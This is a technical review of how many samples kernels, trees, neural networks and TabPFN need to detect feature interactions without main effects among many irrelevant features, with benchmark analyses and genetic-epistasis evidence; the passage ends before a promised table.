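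Abbe and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2023, the leap complexity, which Kou and colleagues summarise. Write the rule as a sum of products of features and put the products in the most favourable order. The leap is the largest number of new features that any product introduces:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each product adds one feature.
- x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 2.
- x₁x₂x₃ on its own has leap 3.

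According to the summary, gradient descent can learn a rule from order d samples if the rule's leap is 1 or 2, and from order d^(leap−1) samples if the leap is larger. At d = 1,000, adding the term x₁x₂ to the three-way parity reduces the samples needed from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring constant factors. The lower-order terms must be large enough to detect, just as the main effects of unbalanced features must be.

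Leap 1 is also the condition under which greedy trees can find most rules with few samples. The lower-order effect must involve one of the interacting features, which the shortcut in LaBonte and Muthukumar's experiments does not.

The distribution of the features also affects how many samples are needed. For methods that use only averages of the label times a function of the features, Abbe and colleagues proved a lower limit of order d^(k−1) for binary features and one of only order d^(k/2) for Gaussian features. The limits agree at k = 2, but at k = 3 and d = 1,000 they are about a million for binary features and 32,000 for Gaussian ones.

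### Classes with the same means and covariances

A difference between classes can also be spread over all the features without changing their means or covariances. Székely and colleagues study this case in the 2025 journal version of their paper. In one class, the features are independent standard normal variables. The other class has the same distribution in every direction except one, t, which is a sum of all d features with weights of equal size and random sign.

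In their main experiment, t in the second class equals +0.95 or −0.95 with equal probability, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.30. It has mean 0 and variance 1, just as in the first class, but its distribution has two peaks instead of one. The average of t³ is zero in both classes by symmetry. The average of t⁴ is 3 in the first class and about 1.35 in the second, so the difference first appears in products of four features. (Single features also differ very slightly, since each contributes to t, but the difference in the average of xⱼ⁴ is only about 0.0000017 at d = 1,000.)

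Székely and colleagues call this the spiked cumulant model. A cumulant combines averages of products to measure what lower-order averages leave unexplained. For normal variables, all cumulants beyond the covariance are zero.

There are about 2^d possible sign patterns for t, so identifying the right one takes about d bits, which suggests that order d samples are enough. Székely and colleagues proved that no test can reliably distinguish the classes when n grows more slowly than d. Above that rate, a standard measure of how far apart the two distributions are grows without limit. This is necessary for a reliable test but does not guarantee one, so they also searched all sign patterns at small d. The search's success rate rose steeply when n was about d.

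An exhaustive search takes exponential time, and faster methods seem to need more data. Székely and colleagues analysed all tests based on low-degree polynomials, meaning a degree only slightly larger than log n. These tests fail if n grows more slowly than d² and succeed if it grows faster, in which case a fourth-degree polynomial in each sample is enough. The exponent matches Abbe and colleagues' limit of d^(k/2) for Gaussian features, with k = 4.

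Whether every fast algorithm needs order d² samples depends on the low-degree conjecture, which says that no polynomial-time algorithm can succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. The conjecture applies only to problems that stay essentially the same after adding a little random noise. This excludes noise-free parities, which Gaussian elimination can solve. The conjecture agrees with known results on many test problems, but nobody has proved it in general. If it holds, then at d = 1,000, ignoring constants, between about a thousand and a million samples contain enough information, but no fast algorithm can use it.

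Two-layer networks with 5d hidden units reached this limit in the experiments. They learned to distinguish the classes when n was of order d², and failed when it was of order d. Random-feature methods, which fix the hidden units at random and train only the output weights, did no better than chance even with order d² samples, because with that many samples they can learn only quadratic rules and this problem needs a fourth-degree one. The counting argument for kernels suggests that these methods would need order d⁴ samples.

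The same experiments included a class difference in variance along one direction, which a quadratic rule can detect. Networks learned this difference with order d samples, while random features took order d². Moving the difference from the covariance to the fourth-order cumulant therefore made the problem harder for both methods and widened the gap between the sample sizes they used.

This gap does not require a single special direction. Székely and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish simple artificial images with sharp edges from Gaussian images with the same means and covariances. With 20 pixels, a network whose hidden units could change freely learned the task, but one whose hidden units stayed close to their starting weights did not, even with 20,000 training images.

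## Experiments that add irrelevant features

The thresholds for kernels, trees and networks come from theorems and idealised calculations. Researchers have also measured how quickly standard software stops detecting an interaction between a known pair of features as irrelevant features are added. These experiments use continuous features, small samples and default settings, so they show how far the theory applies in ordinary practice.

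### Eighty samples and up to 100 noise features

Arevalillo and Navarro ran the older of the two main experiments in 2011. They drew 40 samples per class from each of four two-feature patterns: an XOR, a circle, a V shape and two Gaussian clouds with different means. They then added from one to 100 irrelevant features, each with a standard normal distribution. The four classifiers were a random forest, quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), a support vector machine with a quadratic kernel, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers by weighted vote. They estimated error rates by ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the samples after training on the other nine.

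The error rates rose with the number of noise features in all four patterns. In a second experiment, Arevalillo and Navarro compared 14 classifiers at 2, 10 and 20 features, including nearest neighbours, a neural network and several linear methods. On XOR, QDA was the least affected by noise with up to about ten features. At 20 features every classifier had deteriorated badly.

The theory predicts almost exactly this. When XOR features have a uniform distribution, their correlation within each class is +0.75 or −0.75. The quadratic score needs about d²/(2r²) samples for its signal to equal its noise, and each round of cross-validation trains on 72 samples. Solving for d gives

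d = 0.75 · √(2 · 72) = 9

The simple quadratic score would misclassify about 28 per cent of new cases with 10 features, 37 per cent with 20 and 47 per cent with 100. QDA should do somewhat worse because it also inverts its covariance matrices. With only 36 training samples per class, this is impossible for 36 or more features.

The data still contained enough information to identify the pair, since a search over pairs among 102 features needs only about 20 samples.

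Small differences between the classifiers' error rates mean little, because a rate measured on 80 samples has a standard error of about five percentage points, and only QDA had 100 repeated simulations. The choice of kernel also affected the error rates. With only the two signal features, the quadratic support vector machine misclassified about half the samples from the two Gaussian clouds, because its kernel suits curved boundaries, not straight ones.

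The study used a neural network from a 2011 software package, so its result is weak evidence about networks trained with current methods. But newer software would not change the limit on QDA and quadratic kernels, because it comes from the number of feature products that need weights.

### A thousand samples and up to 2,048 features

The ring and XOR benchmark that Passemiers and colleagues published in December 2024 covers 20 methods for ranking features. The number of features doubles repeatedly from 2 to 2,048, giving 11 sizes. The table shows what share of the two signal features each method ranked in its top two, averaged over these sizes. The last column multiplies the XOR average by 11. This would be the number of sizes at which the method found both features if it found neither at the others.

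| Method | Ring | XOR | XOR, in sizes out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 9.0 |
| Relief | 40.2% | 72.7% | 8.0 |
| CancelOut (sigmoid version) | 34.1% | 60.6% | 6.7 |
| Ten ways of reading a plain network | 29.5–34.1% | 55.3–57.6% | 6.1–6.3 |
| Random forest | 100% | 54.5% | 6.0 |
| TreeSHAP | 100% | 40.2% | 4.4 |
| DeepPINK | 21.2% | 34.1% | 3.8 |
| Random ranking | 18.2% | 18.2% | 2.0 |

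LassoNet, CancelOut and DeepPINK are neural networks with built-in feature selection. TreeSHAP is a second way of scoring features from the same random forest. The ten methods in the fourth row are ways of explaining one ordinary network after training, for example by measuring how much its output changes when a feature changes. Their scores differ by barely two points on XOR, so what the network had learned limited the scores, not the choice of explanation method.

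Most methods lost accuracy sharply from 128 features on. LassoNet was the exception. It ranked both signal features first at every size up to 512, and its average of exactly nine elevenths means that it found neither at 1,024 or 2,048. Up to 512 features, its AUROC also stayed above 90 per cent. (The AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 50 per cent is guessing.)

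The random forest ranked both ring features highest even among 2,048, but its predictions on the ring became worse as the number of features grew. On XOR it did no better than the plain network. The usual reason, which Passemiers and colleagues also give, is that a greedy tree gains nothing from its first split on an XOR feature.

Neural networks, in contrast, did better on XOR than on the ring, although only the ring has main effects. A likely reason is that the quadratic part of the signal, which a network can learn early in training, is stronger for XOR. The XOR label has a correlation of 0.75 with the product of its two centred features, while the ring label's correlation with the square of either centred feature is only about 0.21 in absolute value. A tree can instead split a ring feature near its ends, where positive cases are rare.

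### Comparing the benchmark with the thresholds

Passemiers and colleagues used six-fold cross-validation, so they trained each predictive model on about 833 samples. With that many samples, the quadratic kernel's signal equals its noise at about 31 features. If the Gaussian threshold of d/r² also holds for uniform features, a spectral method based on M could detect the pair among up to about 470 features. A search over pairs needs only 29 samples at 2,048 features, so it has no practical limit here.

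The plain network stopped detecting the pair between 64 and 128 features, so it did better than a fixed quadratic kernel but much worse than the best spectral method. LassoNet's limit, between 512 and 1,024 features, is close to the spectral threshold. This may be a coincidence, because LassoNet favours the original axes and the spectral threshold does not apply to it.

LassoNet adds a linear model to a neural network and lets the network use a feature only if its linear weight is not zero. It starts with all the features and gradually removes them as a penalty increases, so the network can learn to use a feature without a main effect before the penalty can remove it. Internal cross-validation then determines how many features to keep, and Passemiers and colleagues attribute LassoNet's accuracy to this step. In a control experiment where every feature was irrelevant, LassoNet was the only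 method they describe as never fitting the training labels, even with 2,048 features.

Relief's good result is more surprising, since Relief relies on distances between samples. For each sample, it finds the nearest neighbour in each class. It then raises a feature's score by the squared difference from the other-class neighbour and lowers it by the squared difference from the same-class neighbour. In an XOR, a sample from the other class always lies on the opposite side of exactly one signal feature. A close neighbour from the same class usually lies on the same side of both, so the signal features differ slightly more between classes than within them.

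This difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but Relief averages it over all the samples. By a rough calculation for 1,000 samples, a signal feature's score is 3.4 standard errors above zero with 256 features, while the highest irrelevant score is typically about 2.8. With 512 features, the signal feature's score falls to 2.4 and the highest irrelevant score rises to 3.0. Relief should therefore start to fail between 256 and 512 features, which fits its measured score. Nearest neighbours are far more useful for ranking features this way than for predicting labels, because a prediction cannot average over all the samples.

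Passemiers and colleagues give a similar but less exact explanation. They compared distances within classes with distances between classes and found the two distributions hard to tell apart at 256 features (p = 0.045).

### Small networks, early stopping and Adam

The plain network had two hidden layers of 16 units each. Passemiers and colleagues trained it with the Adam optimiser in batches of 64 and set aside a fifth of the training data to decide when to stop. That left about 667 samples for updating the weights, or about 10 per feature at 64 features and 5 per feature at 128. In Montanari and Wang's experiments on a different problem with one hidden direction, a network also found the signal with 10 samples per feature and never found it with 5. The XOR threshold may differ, but the scale is similar.

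The stopping rule may have made matters worse by ending training before the signal emerged. Training stopped when the held-out loss had not improved for five passes through the data (about 50 updates). In the noise-free running example with 128 features, plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 60 updates before a hidden unit's signal weights match the rest. During that time the network can fit the training labels through irrelevant features, which raises the held-out loss. These numbers are only a guide, because Adam changes the pace of learning.

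Longer training alone would not have been enough. When Passemiers and colleagues removed the stopping rule, the network fitted 1,000 random labels with only 64 irrelevant features, a size at which it has more adjustable parameters (1,329) than samples. This overfitting began at about 32 features, which they relate to an older rule of thumb that the number of features should not exceed √n. The quadratic kernel's limit also grows with √n.

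The network's small width is another possible cause. Glasgow's theorem, which covers much wider networks, guarantees only that about a tenth of the hidden units will align with each of the four XOR directions. With 16 units in the first layer, that would be one or two units per direction.

Passemiers and colleagues ran a 12-hour automatic search on each data set to check whether their settings had caused the poor results. The search varied the number and width of the layers, the optimiser, the learning rate, the batch size and several forms of regularisation. On data with many features, the best network for XOR had an AUROC of only 0.576. This makes width and Adam less likely to be the main causes, but the stopping rule is not among the listed settings and could still be one.

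### Combined data sets are not interaction-only

Two other data sets in the benchmark also seem to favour random forests on XOR features. In one, a sample is positive if it satisfies either a ring rule on features 1 and 2 or an XOR rule on features 3 and 4. On average, random forests ranked 88.8 per cent of the four signal features in their top four, compared with 44.6 per cent for LassoNet.

But the XOR rule in this data set has a main effect. To keep the classes balanced, Passemiers and colleagues required the product (x₃ − 0.5)(0.5 − x₄) to exceed 0.0337 instead of zero. A sample with x₃ close to 0.5 can't meet this condition, whatever the value of x₄. The chance of a positive label is therefore about 31 per cent when x₃ is in the middle of its range and 61 per cent when it is at either end, and a tree can use that difference for its first split. The third data set, which adds two features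 with a linear effect, has a higher cut-off of 0.0598 and a stronger main effect, so only the plain XOR data set tests a signal carried by the interaction alone.

MADELON is artificial, although the benchmark classes it as one of its 11 real data sets. Its designers placed clusters at the corners of a five-dimensional cube, gave each cluster a random label, and mixed the 20 useful features with 480 irrelevant ones. Passemiers and colleagues trained a random forest on the top 20 features from each method and combined two measures of accuracy into a score with a maximum of 1. Random forest rankings scored 0.965, LassoNet 0.950 and Relief 0.943. One-feature mutual information scored 0.832, and the methods that explain a plain network scored between 0.61 and 0.65. The mutual information score suggests that the random labels left some main effects, so a forest could make a useful first split here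 too.

The benchmark came out just before the second version of TabPFN and includes no pretrained models like it, so its results are for methods that learn each data set from scratch.

### How TabPFN predicts without further training

TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions for new data tables without changing its weights. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain it to statisticians as a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Its developers generated about 130 million artificial data sets from random causal models, in which each variable is a random function of some others plus noise. They split each data set into labelled rows and test rows, and trained one network to predict the test rows' labels from the labelled rows.

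An analyst gives the finished network a labelled table together with the new cases. The network processes both at once and returns label probabilities for the new cases. Researchers call this in-context learning. If the training has worked, the output is close to an average over all the rules that the artificial data sets could contain, with each rule weighted in proportion to its prior probability and to how well it explains the labelled table.

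Suppose every pair of features is equally likely in advance to determine the label. In the running example, with 1,000 features and no label noise, the average in an ideal version of this method would usually match the right pair's rule after about 26 samples, as a search over pairs does.

The real network may fall short of this ideal. If the artificial data sets it was trained on contain few interactions without main effects, it gives such rules little weight. It also has a fixed number of layers, which may not be enough to search half a million pairs of features while it reads the table. The second version of TabPFN at least has a suitable structure, because some of its layers compare features with one another.

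Zhang and colleagues found that when all of 100 features had the same linear effect, TabPFN predicted much worse than ordinary least squares, and more samples did not help. They suspect that such data sets were rare in the artificial data used to train TabPFN, though those data are not public. But when up to about ten of the 100 features had a linear effect, TabPFN tended to predict better than the lasso. It can therefore ignore many irrelevant features, at least when the relevant ones have main effects.

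### A noise test with main effects

The 2026 study with the most irrelevant features is *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, by Hu and Ghelichi. They gave the second version of TabPFN 1,500 labelled rows with two informative features and increased the total number of features from 4 to 512. Its AUROC stayed high throughout. In three variants of the test, the AUROC at 512 features was 0.997, 0.984 and 0.875, each within about 0.015 of its value at 8 features. In all the reported tests with random features, the two informative features received the most attention inside the network.

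These results provide no evidence about interaction-only signals, because the informative features had main effects. In the main test, each class formed a single Gaussian cluster with a different centre, so at least one feature had a different mean in the two classes. Hu and Ghelichi used scikit-learn, which by default places the centres at corners of a square with sides of length 2. A t-test would detect a shift of that size with far fewer than 1,500 rows.

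One variant used two clusters per class, which fill all four corners of the square. If clusters of the same class were on opposite corners, the layout would resemble an XOR, but Hu and Ghelichi do not describe the layout. Even with opposite corners, the distributions of single features would differ somewhat between the classes, because the software gives each cluster its own random spread.

### Sparse Boolean rules with few features

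Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, used a setup closer to the running example. Their features were independent fair coin flips, but the outcome was a number instead of a class. It was the sum of a constant, normal noise and a few products of up to three features, each product multiplied by a random coefficient. They ran three experiments and scored each method by R², the share of the outcome's variance that the method predicts.

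| Experiment | Features | Training samples | Terms, including the constant | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 10 | 20 to 500 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 8 | 300 | 3 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Few terms | 15 | 400 | 1 to 3 | 0.3 |

Jia and colleagues report that TabPFN performed strongly in all three settings, especially the last. They compared it with ridge regression, random forests, nearest neighbours and an additive model that can include pairs of features. The scores appear only in graphs, so they can't be compared exactly.

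Two of the experiments are easier than they look. Eight binary features have only 256 possible combinations, and 300 random samples cover about 69 per cent of them. A method could therefore predict most test cases by memorizing the outcome for each combination it saw in training. With 10 features, 500 samples still cover about 39 per cent of the combinations.

The third experiment is a better test, because 400 samples cover only about 1 per cent of the 32,768 combinations. With one term there is only the constant, so there is nothing to learn. With two terms, the outcome depends on a single product of one, two or three features, and the signal has no main effects when that product has two or three. TabPFN's success here is good evidence that it can represent and recover pure interactions.

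The experiment with 15 features and 400 samples is weaker evidence about irrelevant features because it has so few features. There are only 575 products of up to three of them, and about 16 samples would be enough to pick out the right one if the noise were negligible. Even a method that cannot select features could learn a pairwise rule from 400 samples, since a quadratic kernel on d features needs roughly d²/2 samples, which is 113 here. At 1,000 features, the same kernel would need half a million.

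Jia and colleagues also trained TabPFN to imitate decision trees on 10,000 samples with 15 features, and TabPFN matched the trees more closely than the additive model did. The trees had been fitted to data with greedy splits, so the test favours rules with main effects.

### Parity without irrelevant features

TabPFN can also learn interactions of much higher order. McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, tested TabPFN's second version on the parity of 3 to 10 binary features. With 10 features and 127 training examples, about 12 per cent of all combinations, it predicted the remaining cases with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

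This result is striking for a method that learns from examples without updating its weights. In a full parity, the closest possible neighbours of a case all have the opposite label, so a method that assumes similar cases have similar labels would do worse than chance.

However, all 10 features in McCarter's test help determine the label, so the model does not have to search for the right set. The label also depends only on how many features equal 1, so a model could learn the rule by adding up each row and checking whether the total is odd or even. Irrelevant features would make that total useless. In the running example with 1,000 features, by contrast, the rule is simple, but the model has to find the right pair among 499,500.

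McCarter also trained on every combination except the one to predict. Removing one case from a balanced table leaves its class one example short, so a model could answer correctly by always predicting the rarer class. The test with 127 examples drawn from 1,024 largely avoids this problem.

### When the table is wider than the model's limit

Tables with more features than the model can process at once pose a practical problem. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the May 2026 version, which averages the predictions of several copies of the model, each of which receives at most 200 features by default. In a table with 2,000 features, a random set of 200 would contain both features of a given pair only about 1 per cent of the time.

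TabPFN-3 assigns the features in turn, so that every feature appears in at least one copy. Ten copies can cover 2,000 features once, but this rule doesn't guarantee that two given features will appear in the same copy. If the assignment is otherwise random, the chance that they share a copy in one round of ten copies is 199/1,999, or about 10 per cent. The table shows how many copies would give a pair a 90 per cent chance of appearing together at least once, assuming each round uses a new random order.

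| Features | Copies per round | Chance of sharing a copy in one round | Copies for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20% | 55 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10% | 220 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 1% | 23,000 |

The last column grows with the square of the number of features, as does the computation needed to test every pair. Prior Labs automatically increases the number of copies for wide tables and used 32 in its best result on such data. With 2,000 features, even if each round used a new order, 32 copies with 200 features each would have less than a 30 per cent chance of including a given pair together in at least one copy.

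A single copy that contains the pair could still be enough if the other copies give each class a probability close to 50 per cent, because the average will then lean towards that copy's prediction. If the other copies overfit, their errors can outweigh its prediction.

For tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3 uses a different rule: it fits a small tree-based model to part of the data and gives each copy the features that were most useful in the trees. Greedy trees cannot detect a pair of features that has no main effects, so this selection would treat both features like irrelevant ones. An interaction-only signal among thousands of features could therefore be less likely to be detected once the table passes 100,000 rows, because the pair might never reach the model.

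The model's internal structure may also matter. The second version of TabPFN alternates between comparing rows and comparing features. TabPFN-3 first processes the features in overlapping groups of three, then compresses each row into a fixed number of values, and only then compares rows. With 200 features, the groups of three contain at most 600 of the 19,900 possible feature pairs. For any other pair, the model must preserve both features through the compression before it can relate their product to the labels. Prior Labs acknowledges that this early compression can become a bottleneck when a table has many rows and many features.

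Prior Labs tested the model on six real data sets, mostly from biology, with 102 to 322 samples and 1,117 to 22,215 features. TabPFN-3 with 32 copies had the best average AUROC, and adding copies improved its results. With the same number of copies, a version of TabPFN-2.5 could do slightly better. That version uses up to 500 features per copy. For a data set with 2,000 features, this increases the chance that a random copy contains a given pair, from 1 to about 6 per cent. The advantage may not come from interactions, since a copy with more features also includes more main effects.

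*TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, September 2026) describes a successor to TabPFN-3 that outperforms it on a broad range of benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure accuracy on whole data sets, where main effects may supply most of the signal, so a model could rank higher without being better at finding pure interactions.

The noise-free running example with 200 features would give a more direct answer, because one copy of TabPFN-3 can take the whole table as input. With 1,000 samples, a one-feature method would perform at chance and the simple quadratic kernel would label about 59 per cent of new cases correctly. A search over pairs would need only about 21 samples to find the rule. Accuracy well above 59 per cent would show that TabPFN-3 selects features jointly. Repeating the test with 2,000 features would show how much of that ability remains when most copies of the model do not receive both features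 of the pair.

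## Real data: how often such signals occur and what a null result shows

Genetics offers the most evidence on whether real classes differ only in feature interactions, as simulated classes can be designed to do. Geneticists call an interaction between genes epistasis. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* distinguishes functional epistasis, in which genes affect each other's function in the cell, from statistical epistasis, in which the effects of variants in a population don't simply add up. The size of statistical epistasis depends on how common the variants are.

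### Missing heritability

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. For most diseases, the variants known in 2012 explained only a minority of the heritability estimated from twins and other relatives. Zuk, Hechter and colleagues argued that part of the rest, the "missing heritability", might not exist (*The mystery of missing heritability*, 2012).

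A common twin estimate of heritability doubles the difference between the correlation of identical twins and that of fraternal twins. This is correct if genetic effects add up, because fraternal twins share half of them. But an interaction requires both variants, so fraternal twins share only a quarter of pairwise interaction effects, as the blog essay *Beneath the surface of the sum* explains. The estimate therefore counts interaction variance 2 × (1 − 1/4) = 1.5 times. Geneticists compare the estimate with the sum of single-variant effects, which leaves that variance out. Zuk and colleagues call the excess phantom heritability.

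In their main model, a trait equals the lowest of several inputs, each of which is a sum of many small effects. The 71 variants then known for Crohn's disease explained 21.5 per cent of its estimated heritability. If the disease depends on the lowest of three inputs, interactions would account for 80 per cent of the unexplained heritability.

Ruan and Liu quote this figure to motivate their work and then illustrate interactions with XOR. Zuk and colleagues' model is very different from XOR because every variant shifts its own input and so has a main effect. In their example, two variants each raise disease risk 1.3-fold. About 4,900 samples give an even chance of finding the variants, while finding their interaction takes about 450,000.

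### Why most genetic variation looks additive

Hill, Goddard and Visscher concluded in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (2008) that additive effects typically account for more than half of genetic variance, and often for nearly all of it. Across 86 human traits, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio expected from additive effects.

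But twin correlations can't settle the question, because interactions push the ratio above two, a shared home environment pushes it below, and the two effects can cancel. Hill and colleagues thought an exact cancellation unlikely. Zuk and colleagues replied that their model produces twin correlations well within the range seen in those 86 traits.

Hill and colleagues' theoretical argument is more relevant to interaction-only signals. One of their models is the running example with three-valued features. A person carries zero, one or two copies of each variant, coded −1, 0 and +1, and the trait depends on the product of the two codes. Main effects appear unless both variants have a frequency of 50 per cent, for the same reason that they appear with unbalanced binary features.

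*Beneath the surface of the sum* uses a different model, in which the trait depends on the product of the two copy numbers themselves, so only people who carry both variants show any effect. If both variants have frequency p, the additive share of the genetic variance in this model is 4p/(1 + 3p).

| Frequency of both variants | Additive share, product of −1, 0, +1 codes | Additive share, product of copy numbers |
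|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 88% | 31% |
| 20% | 69% | 50% |
| 30% | 43% | 63% |
| 40% | 14% | 73% |
| 50% | 0% | 80% |

Most variants have frequencies far from 50 per cent. Averaged over the frequencies that Hill and colleagues expect without natural selection, the additive share in the first model is 87 to 92 per cent, depending on population size. Tests of one variant at a time would therefore usually detect genes that worked exactly like XOR.

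The second model allows more hidden interactions between rare variants, although the variants' main effects never vanish completely. Such interactions are also hard to detect because few people carry both variants. If each variant has a frequency of 5 per cent, fewer than one person in 100 carries both.

Crosses between inbred lines are a better place to look for XOR, because every variant that differs between the lines has a frequency of 50 per cent in the cross. Hill and colleagues found that the additive share averaged 50 per cent in such crosses of maize and 57 per cent in openly pollinated maize, but they considered the comparison inconclusive. Studies of crosses in poultry and mice, however, reported strong epistasis.

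### Reported pairs and a retraction

The best-known claim of many interactions in human data was retracted on 11 August 2021. A group had reported in *Nature* in 2014 that 501 pairs of common variants interacted to influence gene activity in blood, and that many of the results held up in other data. In Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues (2021), *Retraction Note*, the group explains that its test can produce too many false positives when a measured variant is an imperfect stand-in for an unmeasured one with a large additive effect. All 14 authors accepted this interpretation, and 13 agreed to the retraction.

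Suppose an unmeasured variant raises a gene's activity and occurs only on chromosomes that carry both of two measured variants. Activity is then high only when both measured variants are present, which looks like an AND rule even though the unmeasured variant alone causes the increase. Replicating the result in a new sample doesn't rule this out, because the same variants tend to occur together there too. Another team had replicated the 2014 results statistically, then found that unmeasured variants could explain a large fraction of them.

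de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, measured how often this happens. They took real genotypes from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and simulated a trait with one additive variant that explained 1 per cent of the variation. They then tested two other variants for an interaction at the 5 per cent level. With 250,000 people and a squared correlation of about 0.1 between the two variants, 28 per cent of tests were falsely positive. Smaller samples gave fewer false positives. The rate stayed near 5 per cent for variants on different chromosomes, but in the 2014 data the large additive effects inflated the test even for some distant pairs.

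Arevalillo and Navarro applied their block search to 2,000 genes in 40 tumour and 22 normal colon samples. They first removed five outlying samples and the genes with the strongest main effects, which left 57 samples and 1,891 genes. They highlighted four gene pairs in which neither gene alone showed a visible class difference.

They describe the class boundary as almost linear for three of these pairs. If a straight line separates two classes well, some weighted sum of the two genes has a different average in each class, so at least one of the genes must too. Those three pairs therefore probably have weak main effects. Only the fourth pair, H72234 and D29641, has a clearly non-linear pattern.

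With 1.79 million pairs to choose from, chance could also produce some that look convincing. If each gene is coded as high or low and the product of a pair's codes predicts the class, about six pairs would misclassify 11 or fewer of the 57 samples even if no gene were related to cancer. Arevalillo and Navarro did not test the four pairs on other patients or compare them with a search on shuffled labels, so the pairs are only candidate interactions.

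In a more recent search with far more data, van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*, studied 66,280 people, about half of whom had inflammatory bowel disease. They trained networks whose connections follow known links between variants and genes, extracted candidate pairs, and tested those separately. Seven pairs were significant. Any of these that involve nearby variants would need to be checked for an unmeasured cause.

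With that many people, a direct test of all 8.5 billion pairs among the study's 130,071 variants would have a 90% chance of detecting a balanced pair with ρ of only 0.03. The test would take about 16 hours at ten billion multiplications a second.

### What the largest searches could have found

*Beneath the surface of the sum* describes a 2025 study in which Jabalameli and colleagues found no evidence of epistasis among roughly 1,000 common variants associated with height in about 3.6 million 23andMe customers. If they tested every pair, they would usually have detected a correlation as small as 0.0035 between height and the product of two variants. This is strong evidence against interactions among those variants, but all of them were chosen for their main effects, so a pair without main effects would not have been included.

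A 2023 study by Fu and colleagues did not have this restriction. It tested each variant in the UK Biobank for interactions with all the others combined, and found an average of less than one significant variant per trait. This test is good at detecting a variant that interacts weakly with many others, but if the variant interacts with only one, noise from the rest partly hides the interaction.

Evidence for widespread interactions has a similar limit. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* reports that interactions contribute to the heritability of all 25 traits studied in the UK Biobank and 23 of 25 in BioBank Japan. The method uses the results of one-variant tests, so it can detect only interactions that affect those results, which the interactions in the running example do not.

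Exact interaction-only signals are therefore probably rare among common variants, mainly because they require such specific frequencies. The empirical evidence against them is weaker than the cohort sizes suggest, because several of the largest analyses could not have detected them.

### When extra features are noisy copies

Real data also differ from the running example in a way that makes interactions easier to find. Irrelevant features in the example are independent of everything else, but the expression levels of genes often rise and fall in groups, so adding more genes can mean adding more measurements of the same few underlying variables.

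*Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) studies the case where a fixed number of hidden binary variables determine the label and each measured feature is a noisy copy of one of them. It proves that a two-layer network can learn any such rule from a number of samples that grows only as a power of log d, if every hidden variable has a fair share of the total signal and the copies are not too noisy on average. The proof uses simplified training, with one step for the first layer and then many for the second.

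They also tested ordinary training on a parity of three hidden variables, with each feature wrong 20 per cent of the time. Once the number of features, d, was large enough, adding more barely changed how many samples the network needed. By contrast, gradient methods need on the order of d² samples for a parity of three single features.

The copies help because their errors average out. With 300 features, each hidden variable has 100 copies, and a majority vote among them is almost always right. Two copies of the same variable have a correlation of 0.36, so PCA can find the groups from a few dozen samples without using labels. The parity then involves only three variables instead of 300 features.

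Copies also make a one-feature filter less damaging. Suppose that 1,000 features include 20 such copies of each of two hidden variables, and the label is the product of the two variables. No copy has a main effect, so a filter that keeps the best 50 features still keeps signal features only by chance. But it keeps at least one copy of each variable about a quarter of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent when there are only two signal features.

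The theorem does not cover the running example, where every feature is its own hidden variable and the number of hidden variables grows with d.

Cornacchia and Massoulié tested a network on real data from about 12,000 blood cells of three types: B cells, monocytes, and a combined group of T cells and natural killer cells. They trained it on the most variable genes and increased the number of genes included. At each sample size, accuracy was nearly the same for all gene counts from 200 up. However, the three types form well-separated groups in a t-SNE plot made without the labels, and many genes probably have large main effects. The test supports the claim that redundant genes do little harm, but it does not show that a network can find an interaction-only signal in such data.

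### What a classifier at chance level establishes

If a classifier labels 50 of 100 held-out cases correctly, its true accuracy could easily be 55 per cent. A larger test set measures accuracy more precisely but does not help the classifier learn.

Even a true accuracy close to 50 per cent does not rule out an interaction. With 1,000 features, the quadratic kernel stays near chance on data where a search over pairs of features easily finds the signal. A classifier's failure is evidence only against differences it could have learned from its training samples, such as a large main effect.

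The same caution applies to tests of interactions. In Zuk and colleagues' example, a study of 100,000 people would probably find all the variants, but its chance of detecting a given interaction would be around 1 per cent or less. A 50 per cent chance would require 450,000 people. The researchers might conclude that the disease is additive, even though more than half of its estimated heritability is phantom.

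### Planting a pair in the real table

An analyst can measure what a null result is worth by adding a known signal to the data and checking whether the analysis finds it. van Hilten and colleagues did something similar with simulated genotypes, including pairs without main effects. Using the real table keeps its sample size, its correlated features and its main effects. The steps are:

1. For each sample, toss a fair coin to get a sign a, which is +1 or −1. Set a second sign b equal to a·y with probability (1+ρ)/2 and to −a·y otherwise, where y is the real label.
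2. Pick two real features at random and replace their values. For the first feature, draw each new value from the upper half of the old column if a = +1 and from the lower half if a = −1. Use b in the same way for the second.
3. Repeat the full analysis, including any filtering and tuning, and record whether it reports both features.
4. Do this 100 times at each of several values of ρ, with a new pair each time.

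The coin toss makes a and b each independent of the label, so neither planted feature has a main effect, even if the classes have unequal sizes. The product ab matches the label with probability (1+ρ)/2.

Suppose two analysts find nothing in a study of 100 patients and 2,000 genes. The first kept the 50 genes with the largest t-values and tested pairs of those. The second coded every gene as above or below its median and tested all 1,999,000 pairs with a Bonferroni correction. For a pair to pass, the product of its two codes must match at least 78 of the 100 labels, or at most 22. The table gives the share of planted pairs that each method should find.

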